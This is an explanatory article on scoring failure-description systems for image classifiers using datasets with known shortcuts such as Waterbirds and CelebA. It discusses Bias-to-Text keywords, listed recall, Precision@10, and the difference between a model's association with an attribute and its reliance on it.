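# Using image datasets with known shortcuts to score descriptions of model failures

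## How a documented shortcut serves as an answer key

An image classifier sorts photographs into classes after training on examples that people have labelled. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the classifier can get most cows right from the grass alone, and it will then do badly on a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. Papers also call a shortcut a "spurious attribute" or a "bias".

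Searching for shortcuts by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have built description systems that do it automatically. Such a system usually takes a trained classifier and a collection of images and returns failure descriptions, which are words, phrases or sentences describing inputs on which the classifier does badly, such as "cows on sand". Some descriptions will be wrong, and checking them is hard because nobody has a full list of an ordinary classifier's failures. Evaluators therefore commonly run the system on a dataset with a shortcut that the dataset's makers or later researchers have already documented. The documented shortcuts form a reference list that serves as the answer key, and a description is a hit if the evaluators accept that it names an entry on the list.

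### Groups, slices and two ways of training

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the training set holds 500 photographs of each. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A group is the set of images with the same class and the same value of the listed attribute, here the background, so there are four groups. The table shows invented training counts for each group and invented results for two classifiers, A and B, on 100 new photographs per group.

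| Group | Training photographs | Correct out of 100, classifier A | Correct out of 100, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 98 | 97 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 55 | 95 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 97 | 96 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 70 | 95 |

Both classifiers get about 96% right on photographs with the same mix as the training set. But their worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 55% for A and 95% for B. Real classifiers can have a gap between average and worst-group accuracy similar to A's. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with a planted background shortcut.

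A slice is a set of images with something in common on which the model makes unusually many errors. For classifier A, the cows on sand are both a group and a slice. A might also do badly on cows behind fences, which would be a slice but not a group, because nobody has labeled which images show fences.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all training images, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The 25 cows on sand make up only 2.5% of the images, so errors on them add little to the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, which requires a group label for every training image. Group DRO does not always help on its own. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of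 41.1% with either method, and group DRO reached 86.7% only after a strong penalty kept the model from fitting every training image.

Certain datasets became answer keys in large part because they had those group labels. Researchers wanted the labels for training and scoring robust classifiers, so they were already available to anyone who needed a known shortcut to look for. The original use continues, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports average and worst-group accuracy on the same datasets.

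Many of the systems also use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions that scores how well a text fits an image. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text, in a shared space where matching pairs end up similar (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025, *CUBIC*). The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

### The test in order

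Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run the test on a classifier trained with ERM on a dataset with a documented shortcut. Their system, Bias-to-Text, collects the images of one class that the classifier got wrong. For classifier A and the cow class, these would be 45 photographs on sand and 2 on grass. A captioning model writes a sentence about each image, and a keyword extractor picks out the words that recur, which might be "cow", "beach" and "fence".

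The next step filters those words. For each word $a$, the system computes

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \text{wrong images}) - \text{sim}(a, \text{right images}),$$

where sim is the average CLIP similarity between the word and the images in that pile. "Cow" fits both piles about equally and scores near zero. "Beach" fits the wrong pile better and stays. The evaluators then compare the remaining words with the reference list.

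This last comparison is loose, because the listed shortcut is grass and the system produced "beach". Kim and colleagues note in a footnote that their keywords are technically the opposite of the shortcut. For the class of blond people, their system returns "man", while the attribute that goes with blond hair in the data is "woman". An evaluator therefore has to accept the opposite attribute as a match, and also has to decide how specific a word may be. Kim and colleagues count "bamboo" as a more specific name for the land background in Waterbirds, which seems reasonable, but a stricter reader could ask whether bamboo is a separate problem.

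*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) makes a similar comparison on handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the digit. For the digit 2, the documented colour is blue, and the generated labels are "blue point", "blue", "bleu", "wavelet" and "bluepoint". Four of the five refer to blue, so the labels clearly match the documented shortcut. "Wavelet" is unexplained but does not change that.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) first sorts the images into slices and then names the slices from captions. Méndez and colleagues don't use misclassified images. Their classifier is a linear boundary in CLIP's space, so they can add a word to a text, such as changing "person" to "eyeglasses, person", and measure how far this moves the text towards one side of the boundary. They do this for about 160,000 candidate phrases and then drop the ones that legitimately belong to the class.

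### Association, reliance and failure

A hit can seem to establish three facts when the evaluators have checked only one. The first is association, which means that the attribute is correlated with the class in the data. The second is reliance, which means that the trained model uses the attribute, so changing only the attribute changes the model's answers. The third is failure, which means that the model does worse on images without the attribute.

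Suppose classifiers A and B are trained on the same photographs, in which 95% of the cows stand on grass. When the cows in 100 grass photographs are cut out and pasted onto sand, A loses 43 of its 98 correct answers and B loses 2. A relies on the background and often fails without it, while B hardly relies on it at all. A description of B's failures that left out backgrounds would therefore be correct, but it would lose points under the answer key for missing the listed shortcut.

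A model trained on data that contains a shortcut may not rely on it. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that this depends on how often the attribute and class occur together, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the class. In their simplest example, a model that receives only greyscale input trains on coloured digits, so it cannot use colour even though colour is correlated with the digit. Consistent with this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports from theory and experiment that how available a feature is to a model can outweigh how well it predicts the class. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) calls some spurious features benign, arguing that spurious features do harm only when they are easier to learn than the features that define the class.

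Experimenters can deliberately increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. For one experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the researchers made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller so that the shortcut would affect the model more. Shrinking a bird makes it harder to see without changing its background label.

The cleanest measurements of the gap between a pattern's association with a label and a model's reliance on that pattern come from text rather than images. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) study MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but they point out that this odds ratio alone does not show whether a given model uses the word. To test for reliance, they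 have a language model rewrite each example to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, then check whether the classifier's probability for the associated label drops. Of ten patterns, the language model BERT relied on nine and its relative RoBERTa on six, after training on the same data. On sentiment classification, the check found no pattern in use. An answer key that listed all ten MNLI patterns would accurately describe the dataset but include four that RoBERTa did not rely on.

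A classifier can also rely on a shortcut without making errors. Its confidence might drop from 99% to 70% when a cow stands on sand, yet it might still answer "cow" every time. The test set can also hide failures. If it contains no cows on sand or camels on grass, classifier A appears accurate. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, raise this problem against every method that works from misclassified images. Yenamandra and colleagues add that a large model may have memorised the rare images, so it makes no errors on them for a search to find.

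Suppose people photographed the cows on sand from far away. A classifier trained with all backgrounds blacked out could still do badly on these images, because the cows are small. "Cows on sand" would then correctly describe which images the classifier gets wrong, but would misleadingly suggest that the sand causes the errors. Something like this may have happened in a dataset that Bell and colleagues built from images of animals and plants in Asia and Europe. Region is correlated with class in this dataset, but a simple classifier working from pretrained image features could not identify the region better than chance, so a model has little to exploit. Accuracy still varied between the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.47 points (compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds), presumably because some groups are harder to classify. On ImageNetBG, a benchmark meant to expose background effects, the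 standard deviation is 0.65 points, which leaves hardly any worst group to describe.

Evaluations differ in how thoroughly they check that a model relies on the documented shortcut. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) keeps a trained model only if its accuracy on the listed slice is more than 10 points lower than on the rest of the data. This shows that the model fails on the slice, but not that it relies on the shortcut. Choi and Lim train no classifier. Their system searches for visual concepts that are unusually common in one class of the training images, and it scores 100% on Waterbirds and on the celebrity faces, in the same comparison as systems that analyze a classifier's errors. Working without a classifier is a strength for auditing a dataset, but it makes the score weak evidence about what any particular model does.

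Testing directly whether a model relies on a visual attribute means running experiments on the model. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does this and revises its guesses based on the results. The paper also notes that standard benchmarks for reliance remain limited.

### Listed recall and Precision@10

Listed recall, the more direct of the two common scores, is the share of the listed shortcuts that the system named. If the reference list for the toy dataset has two entries, grass for cows and sand for camels, and the system returns "cow on a beach", "cow behind a fence" and "cow at dusk", it has one hit and a listed recall of one half. Many reference lists have a single entry, which makes listed recall pass or fail. Longer outputs have more chances of a hit, so some evaluators cap them. Méndez and colleagues, for example,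 check whether the known bias is among the top one, three or five concepts.

Papers seldom use the term "listed recall". The nearest published measure is the discovery rate, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. It is the share of a model's true blindspots (their word for slices) that the system's output covers. They compute it from sets of images, using synthetic data in which they planted every blindspot and so know them all.

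Precision@10 takes the ten images that the system ranks highest for an attribute and gives the share that really have it. If nine of the ten photographs at the top of a slice show cows on sand, the slice scores 0.9 for that entry. When there are several listed slices, Yenamandra and colleagues match each one with whichever returned slice fits it best and average the results:

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max_{j} P_k(s_i, \hat{s}_j).$$

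Here $l$ is the number of listed slices, and $P_k(s_i, \hat{s}_j)$ is the share of the top $k$ images in returned slice $\hat{s}_j$ that belong to listed slice $s_i$. Their system returns 36 slices per class, so 72 for cows and camels together. If the best match for cows on sand has nine correct images among its top 10 and the best match for camels on grass has six, the score is 0.75. The other 70 slices do not affect the score, however good or bad they are.

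Precision@10 scores only the images in a slice, so the cows-on-sand slice would still get 0.75 if its name were wrong or missing. Eyuboglu and colleagues report results for finding slices and naming them separately. Across 1,235 test settings, their system found 36% of the slices, and it produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. A high Precision@10 is therefore no direct evidence that a person reading the descriptions would learn what is wrong with the model.

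Both scores depend on the reference list. Reference lists are normally partial ground truth, meaning that their entries are true but other true answers are missing. A description that names something absent from the list, like the fence, is an unlisted finding. If a test on the model confirms it, it is also a valid finding, but it can still count as an error. Scores can also be inflated by rediscovery, which means naming a shortcut that was already in print for that dataset. For example, *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recovers "water" and "Forest" from Waterbirds captions. A system can score well through rediscovery, and so might a blind baseline, which is a language model asked to guess the shortcut without seeing the classifier or its errors.

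## Waterbirds: one planted background shortcut

Waterbirds is a useful first case because its makers planted the shortcut themselves, so at least one entry on its reference list is beyond dispute. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with a mask that marks the pixels of each bird.

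The task is to sort the pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues count a species as a waterbird if it is a seabird (such as an albatross, gull, pelican or tern) or waterfowl (such as a mallard, grebe or merganser). Every other species in CUB counts as a landbird. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

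| Group | Share of its class | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | about 1,060 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 56 |
| Landbirds on land | 95% | about 3,490 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | about 185 |

Sagawa and colleagues state the total and the size of the smallest group. The other three sizes are approximate because they follow from those two numbers and the 95% rule. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, an imbalance unrelated to backgrounds. Labeling ambiguous images "landbird" therefore raises a classifier's average accuracy but makes it misclassify more waterbirds on any background.

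The reference list of shortcuts for Waterbirds has one entry, the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still describes the dataset as having two classes and one spurious attribute, which together make four groups. The shortcut is familiar enough that the paper's prompt for a vision-language model includes an instruction to ignore the background when identifying the type of bird.

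The *Dataset Card for Waterbirds* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, shows a species name next to each class and background, with several crested auklets on water and one on land. An evaluator could therefore calculate accuracy for each species. But the reference list doesn't include species, so "often gets crested auklets wrong" would be an unlisted finding even if it were true.

### A validation set without the correlation

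A system that works from misclassified images may find none in the training set. The standard ERM classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained got 100% of its training images right, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Evaluators therefore use images that the classifier was not trained on.

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 such images, which Sagawa and colleagues drew at random from CUB's training split. Choi and Lim report that the test set has 5,794 images. In both sets, half of each class is on water and half on land, so the background no longer predicts the class.

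Splitting the validation waterbirds evenly between land and water backgrounds gives more mistakes to caption, which makes a recurring word much easier to notice. If waterbirds make up the same share of the validation set as of the training set, there are about 280 of them, with 140 on land. If the classifier gets 60% of those 140 right, which is the worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured on the test set, it makes 56 mistakes. If 95% of the waterbirds were on water instead, as in the training set, only 14 would be on land, and the classifier would make five or six mistakes on them.

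But somebody had to know about the background to balance it. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the sets to measure accuracy on rare groups and compare training methods under stable settings. They point out that in a typical application the validation set might be a random part of the available data, with the same skew, and that they could avoid this only because they generate the images. A description system that does well on Waterbirds has found a shortcut after someone else made the resulting failures common. This is much easier than finding an unknown shortcut in a skewed sample, so a good score is only weak evidence that the system could do that.

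Because of the balancing, Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so the average can stay high even when accuracy on the worst group is low.

### Bias-to-Text, step by step

Kim and colleagues apply Bias-to-Text (B2T) to an existing ResNet-50, a standard image network, released with the code for group DRO. They use the version trained with ERM and run B2T separately on each class of the validation set.

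The captioning model, ClipCap, describes each misclassified image. One waterbird misclassified as a landbird got the caption "biological species in a bamboo forest", and one landbird misclassified as a waterbird got "a bird in the water". The YAKE algorithm then extracts up to 20 keywords of at most three words each from the captions.

CLIP then scores each keyword by how much better it fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues also report each keyword's subgroup accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on images of that class whose captions contain the keyword. A keyword with a high score and a low subgroup accuracy is a strong candidate for a shortcut.

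These are all the keywords for the two classes, with subgroup accuracies in percent:

| Landbird keyword | Accuracy | Score | Waterbird keyword | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ocean | 44.4 | 3.41 | forest | 61.5 | 2.12 |
| beach | 74.7 | 2.83 | woods | 62.5 | 1.94 |
| surfer | 55.6 | 2.73 | tree | 41.7 | 1.45 |
| boat | 64.7 | 2.16 | branch | 35.7 | 1.20 |
| dock | 75.0 | 1.56 | prey | 70.0 | 0.20 |
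| water | 75.0 | 1.38 | wild | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| lake | 80.0 | 1.17 | bird of prey | 66.7 | -0.03 |
| rocks | 76.5 | 1.02 | species | 74.2 | -0.05 |
| sunset | 70.0 | 0.88 | area | 0.0 | -0.09 |
| kite | 64.6 | 0.67 | biological species | 74.2 | -0.11 |
| sky | 84.2 | 0.28 | bird in flight | 50.0 | -0.27 |
| flight | 62.5 | 0.23 | biological | 74.2 | -0.28 |
| flies | 73.3 | -0.17 | bird | 62.5 | -0.36 |
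| person | 86.9 | -0.38 | person | 81.3 | -0.41 |
| pond | 87.0 | -0.47 | bird flying | 75.0 | -0.42 |
| biological species | 95.5 | -0.48 | eagle | 95.5 | -0.69 |
| biological | 93.4 | -0.55 | bald | 60.0 | -0.69 |
| species in flight | 44.4 | -0.92 | snow | 66.7 | -0.80 |
| species | 93.4 | -0.97 | great bird | 0.0 | -0.80 |
| bird | 93.8 | -1.64 | large bird | 50.0 | -1.05 |

For comparison, Kim and colleagues report whole-class accuracies of 75.6% for waterbirds and 89.9% for landbirds. In their description of the dataset, they instead give 86.66% and 91.24% for the ERM classifier, and they don't explain the difference.

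### Which keywords count as hits

Eighteen of the 40 keywords have a positive score. Six of these are clear hits because they name a land or water background in ordinary words: "forest" and "woods" for waterbirds, and "ocean", "beach", "water" and "lake" for landbirds. Waterbirds has only one listed shortcut, so any one of the six would give a listed recall of 100%.

Another five keywords name something narrower than the background. "Tree" and "branch" are parts of a forest, while "surfer", "boat" and "dock" are what a photograph of the sea or a lake might contain. "Bamboo" is not among the 20 waterbird keywords above, but Kim and colleagues show it elsewhere as the keyword for a misclassified waterbird. It also names part of the planted shortcut, because bamboo forest is one of the two kinds of land background that Sagawa and colleagues used. I would accept all of these as hits, although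 doing so discards whatever a user might have learned from the extra detail.

The remaining seven are "prey", "wild", "rocks", "sunset", "kite", "sky" and "flight", and the reference list gives no way to judge them. Rocks and sunsets may simply be common in seaside photographs. A landbird in flight could be hard to classify for a reason unrelated to water.

Sagawa and colleagues controlled the background but used the birds as they appeared in CUB, so the keyword "flight" may point to another shortcut. If seabirds are photographed in flight more often than landbirds in CUB, flight would correlate with the waterbird class, and the classifier might mistake a flying landbird for a waterbird. The landbird results fit this guess, with a positive score and 62.5% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the class. The waterbird results are mixed. "Bird in flight" and "bird flying" have negative scores,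 as expected, but their accuracies of 50.0% and 75.0% are no higher than the 75.6% for the class. The keyword table doesn't separate flight from background, since a landbird in flight may also be over water, so comparing flying and perched landbirds on the same kind of background would help settle the question.

Kim and colleagues sorted keywords in a similar way to label the background of each image with CLIP. They described land with "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch", and water with "ocean", "beach", "surfer", "boat", "dock", "water" and "lake". These are exactly the 11 keywords in the clear and narrower categories. They left the other seven out of the labels, although "rocks", "sunset", "kite" and "flight" appear in the prompts they wrote to make CLIP itself a more robust classifier.

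Kim and colleagues report that B2T picks out waterbirds on land and landbirds on water far better than Domino and Failure Direction, two earlier systems that look for groups of errors or directions of error in CLIP's space. But the B2T labels consist of words that people had sorted into land and water, knowing that this distinction mattered, and the earlier systems had no such help. The comparison shows that good names for the background lead to good labels of the background, but it is weak evidence that B2T would outperform the other systems where the shortcut is unknown.

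### Reading the accuracies

Subgroup accuracies can hint at failures more specific than the listed one. Half the landbirds in the validation set are on water. Even if the classifier got every landbird on land right, an accuracy of 89.9% for the class would mean 79.8% for landbirds on water, so the true accuracy for that group is at least that high. The same reasoning gives at least 51.2% for waterbirds on land. (With the other pair of class accuracies, the limits rise to about 82% and 73%.)

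Accuracy for several keywords is far below these limits. It is 44.4% for landbirds whose captions mention an ocean and 55.6% for those with a surfer. For waterbirds, it is 41.7% with a tree and 35.7% with a branch. If "ocean" were just another way to say "water background", accuracy on the ocean landbirds should be close to 80% or above.

Chance could explain a lot of this. Kim and colleagues don't report how many images each percentage is based on, but the smallest counts that match the reported percentages are 4 out of 9 for "ocean" and 5 out of 14 for "branch". If "branch" has only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 16% to 61%, and the upper end nearly reaches the figure for "forest". The accuracies of exactly zero for "area" and "great bird" also look like they come from very few images.

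The water words show some sign of a real pattern, though. Accuracy is lower for the sea words (44.4% for "ocean" and 74.7% for "beach") than for the fresh-water words (80.0% for "lake" and 87.0% for "pond"). "Pond" even has a negative score, although a pond is a water background. Perhaps the classifier treats the sea as stronger evidence of a waterbird than it does a lake. Or perhaps the captioning model mentions the ocean mainly when the bird is small or hard to make out, and the classifier does poorly on those images whatever the background. Measuring accuracy separately for the two kinds of water background would be a first step in checking this. "Landbirds on the ocean" might be a more accurate failure description than "landbirds on water", but both would get the same credit for naming the background.

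Scores and accuracies also don't always agree. "Branch" has both the lowest score and the lowest accuracy of the four forest words, so ranking by score puts the worst subgroup last among them. "Species in flight" has the same 44.4% accuracy as "ocean" but a score of -0.92, so keeping only positive scores would discard it. Kim and colleagues do report a correlation of -0.98 for landbirds between a keyword's score and a measure of how well the keyword separates right from wrong answers. But that measure seems to use the same CLIP similarities and classifier errors as the score, which would make a strong correlation unsurprising.

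### What the captions leave out

B2T can only find attributes that appear in the generated captions. Choi and Lim observe that these captions are often accurate at a general level but lack the detail needed to capture the attribute in question. On Waterbirds, ClipCap seems to usually describe an animal as a "biological species", which would not help if the classifier had trouble with one particular species. The dataset still suits a caption-based system well because its backgrounds, such as forests and beaches, fill most of the picture and have common names.

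The captions can also contain errors that resemble the classifier's. Kim and colleagues tried two other ways of extracting keywords, and both gave "seagull" as a keyword for misclassified landbirds, a class that should contain no gulls. The captioning model probably labelled a bird at the seaside a "seagull", so it may have relied on the background just as the classifier did. This error happens to point readers towards the right answer, but with a less familiar shortcut, a similar error could just as easily lead them to blame the species.

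Kim and colleagues accept that the captioning and scoring models may be biased, and they want people to keep checking the results. They also found that the system fails on unfamiliar kinds of image. Given chest X-rays, ClipCap produced captions about a broken nose and a broken neck. Good results on bird photographs therefore don't show that the system works on medical images, where undetected shortcuts could do more harm.

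### The 2025 replication

*Revisiting B2T* (El Kayouhi et al., 2025) tested five claims from the original paper, using the published code and new implementations. It confirmed that B2T can identify whether a word represents a bias, that B2T can extract such words from the captions of misclassified images, and that B2T outperforms other bias-discovery systems. It partly confirmed that adding the keywords to CLIP's prompts improves CLIP's accuracy. It rejected the claim that B2T identifies labelling errors, because B2T did not find relevant ones.

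The confirmations make it unlikely that the main results depend on a quirk of the original code. They are weaker evidence about what "flight" or "kite" means on Waterbirds, since repeating the procedure doesn't test each keyword on the classifier. The rejected claim also matters here, because a mislabelled image looks like a classifier error even when the classifier is right, and the keywords apparently can't be relied on to identify such images.

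### Errors in the species labels

The species labels in CUB contain errors. According to *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018), laypeople built the dataset without supervision from biologists. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that the makers of NABirds, a later collection of bird photographs, found about 4% of CUB's labels wrong. The paper introduces CUB++, a cleaner version that uses these corrections and leaves out 119 images because the bird belonged to none of the 200 species.

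A 4% error rate in species labels should mean a much lower error rate in the Waterbirds classes. People mostly confuse species that look alike, such as two gulls, and mistaking one gull for another doesn't change the class. The class is wrong only when a waterbird is labeled as a landbird or the reverse, and neither paper counts those errors.

If the 4% of species labels that are wrong are spread evenly, they affect about 11 of the roughly 280 waterbirds in the validation set. At 75.6% accuracy, the classifier gets about 68 waterbirds wrong. Even if every species error also confused a waterbird with a landbird, mislabelled images would make up around a sixth of the misclassified images that B2T captions. The real share is probably far smaller, and too small to produce "forest" as the top keyword. Label errors could matter for a keyword based on only a few images.

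The mapping from species to class needs its own check, because an error there would mislabel a whole species. For example, a script that searched for "tern" anywhere in a species name would also match "Western" and label the western meadowlark a waterbird. The dataset includes the species names, so anyone can check for this in a few minutes.

### Bird colour, an attribute nobody planted

Correcting the labels would not remove the attributes that came with the bird images from CUB. For example, *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between bird colour and the landbird class.

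Sebra is not a description system, because it produces no words. It ranks the training images of each class by how strongly they display shortcuts, on the assumption that images with more shortcuts are easier to learn. A network trains on all the images, and whenever its probability for the correct class of an image passes a threshold, the method removes that image from training and adds it to the ranking. The network then has to learn from what is left. If it first learned to recognise cows by grass, the cows on grass leave early, and it must find another cue for the rest. During training, each remaining image has the weight

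$$u = p^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the network's current probability for the correct class and $\beta$ is a setting that the researchers choose. Easier images therefore count for more, which makes the network finish with one easy cue before it moves on to harder ones. A person then looks at the images that left at about the same time and tries to see what they share.

Sebra's ranking worked well in a test where the correct order is known. Kappiyath and colleagues ran it on UrbanCars, a synthetic dataset of city and country cars with two planted shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. The correct order starts with images that have both shortcuts, followed by those with only the stronger one, those with only the weaker one, and those with neither. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each ranking matched this order, with 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an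 unrelated one. Sebra scored 0.85, compared with 0.40 for an earlier method that needs human supervision and 0.12 for a ranking from ordinary training.

They then used the ranking to train a classifier that relies less on shortcuts. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by an average of 10.57 points when one or both shortcuts were missing, compared with 31.90 points for ERM. Group DRO, which needs labels for the shortcuts, lost 10.30 points. So the ranking captures something the models use.

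The evidence for bird colour is much weaker. Kappiyath and colleagues found the correlation by looking through the groups of images that Sebra had ranked as highly spurious, and they illustrate it with examples. They don't count how often each colour occurs in each class or test whether a classifier's answers change with the colour. They used the same method, with the same gaps, to find that a car's colour and appearance correlate with the city-car class in UrbanCars. Sebra's good score measures how well it orders the planted shortcuts, so it isn't evidence for either finding.

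The correlation is plausible, since many seabirds are white, grey or black, and landbirds come in a wider range of colours. It is less clear whether colour should count as a shortcut. A pasted background has no connection with the bird, but plumage helps people tell species apart, and species determines the class. Sebra cannot make this distinction because it ranks images by how easy they are to learn, and legitimate features can also be easy to learn. However, a classifier that recognises landbirds by bright colours could fail on a crow, and its user would want to know that.

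B2T came close to finding the same attribute. When Kim and colleagues took the most frequent words in the captions instead of using YAKE, "yellow" was among the 20 keywords for misclassified landbirds. This may only be because many landbirds are yellow. If the classifier treats yellow as a sign of a landbird, it should do better on yellow landbirds, so "yellow" should fit the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones. The word's CLIP score would show whether it does, but Kim and colleagues don't report it.

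For now, then, bird colour is an unlisted finding with a plausible association, and no one has tested whether the classifier relies on it. One could use the species names to pick out landbirds with the grey and white plumage of seabirds, and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on brighter landbirds against the same background. A stronger test would use CUB's masks to recolour the birds and leave everything else unchanged. Even without those masks, the work would be manageable. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, an annotator spent a little over four hours marking the bird by hand in 287 images, which was enough to train a detector that separates birds from backgrounds in the whole training set.

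## CelebA: forty labelled attributes, one treated as the answer

CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces that Liu, Luo, Wang and Tang published in 2015. Every photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as having blond hair, wearing eyeglasses or a hat, smiling, and being male. The classifier's task is usually to tell blond people from everyone else. The reference list of shortcuts then has a single entry, gender, because very few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on this version, and Kim and colleagues later used it to test B2T, which takes keywords from captions of misclassified images.

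Nobody planted this shortcut, and the correlation is less tidy than in Waterbirds, where each background goes with one class. In CelebA, being a man almost rules out blond hair, but being a woman doesn't imply it, since most of the women aren't blond either. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that correlations in real data are often lopsided like this, so researchers should measure them separately for each value of an attribute. Their measure is

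$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid a)\big),$$

where $y$ is the class and $a$ is a value such as "man". KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, so $\rho_a$ captures how much knowing $a$ changes the odds of each class. Kuang and colleagues find much higher values in purpose-built benchmarks than in real-world datasets, a category in which they include CelebA. A hit on CelebA should therefore say a bit more about ordinary data than a hit on Waterbirds. But nobody controlled the other attributes either, so gender may not be the only thing that goes wrong, or even the main one.

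### Other shortcuts the labels allow

Forty labels give 1,560 ways to choose one attribute as the class and another as the shortcut. For example, heavy makeup could be the class, with gender still as the shortcut. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) explains part of its method with the usual pair reversed, so that the classifier recognises gender and hair colour is the shortcut.

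Méndez and colleagues used this freedom to test CUBIC, their system that adds words to a text and measures how far it moves towards one side of a classifier's boundary. They kept 20 of the 40 attributes and dropped subjective ones such as beauty or a big nose. For each pair of class and attribute, they then discarded photographs until the two were correlated to a chosen degree, which they measure with

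$$\theta = \frac{\text{images with exactly one of the class and the attribute}}{\text{images with both or neither}}.$$

Suppose the class is "wears a hat" and the attribute is "wears eyeglasses". At $\theta = 0$, everyone in a hat wears glasses and nobody else does. At $\theta = 0.05$, there is one exception for every 20 photographs that fit the pattern. Six values of $\theta$ and two directions of correlation give 12 datasets per pair, or more than 4,000 in total.

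Their answer key comes from the trained classifier instead of from earlier papers. They compute a score for each attribute $C$. With hats as the class and glasses as the attribute, it is

$$\Delta_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_1 - h_0) - (b_1 - b_0)\big],$$

where $h$ is the percentage of people in hats whom the classifier gets right, $b$ is the same for bareheaded people, and the subscript is 1 for those with glasses and 0 for those without. With invented numbers, suppose the classifier recognises 95% of the hats on people with glasses and 65% of those on people without. It correctly answers "no hat" for 70% of bareheaded people with glasses and 96% of those without. Then $\Delta_C$ is 28, so the classifier treats glasses as evidence of a hat. The attribute with the highest value is the correct answer for one class, and the attribute with the lowest value is the correct answer for the other. An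 attribute that is common in the data but has no effect on accuracy therefore doesn't become the answer.

Without a list of candidates to choose from, CUBIC's top concept was correct in 21.25% of cases and B2T's in 4.39%. Allowing five guesses raised these rates to 37.31% and 14.46%. Even with a list, CUBIC's top concept was correct in only 31.05% of cases.

The comparison is probably unfair to B2T. Méndez and colleagues took the validation and test photographs from the same resampled data, so at $\theta = 0$ there are no exceptions for the classifier to get wrong and B2T to caption. They also used classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder, which suits CUBIC because CUBIC works in the same space. Still, B2T's listed recall on the usual version of CelebA is perfect because it returns "man". If B2T rarely finds the answer once the answer changes, that one success is weak evidence of how it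 would do on a new dataset.

Using thousands of datasets also makes the percentages more stable. On Waterbirds, the same experiment has only 12 datasets with two answers each, so B2T's 33.33% and CUBIC's 29.17% are eight and seven correct answers out of 24. A difference of one answer is too small to rank the systems.

### The 180 blond men

According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, CelebA's test split has 180 photographs of blond men and 9,767 of women who are not blond. An ordinary classifier does worst on the blond men, so its worst-group accuracy is measured on just those 180 photographs.

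Each of those photographs changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Kim and colleagues quote a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% for ERM, and with 180 photographs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 55%. The same accuracy measured on the 9,767 women would have a margin of error of less than one point. The interval for the blond men is likely too narrow, because CelebA has several photographs of the same person and the 180 photographs may show far fewer than 180 men.

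Small differences in worst-group accuracy are therefore hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues trained one classifier with group DRO using CelebA's gender labels and another using labels that CLIP assigned using the keyword "man". Worst-group accuracy was 90.0% with CelebA's labels and 90.4% with CLIP's. The researchers suggest that CLIP's labels may have worked better because CelebA's contain errors. But if blond men are still the worst group, a difference of 0.4 points amounts to less than one photograph, so it doesn't need an explanation.

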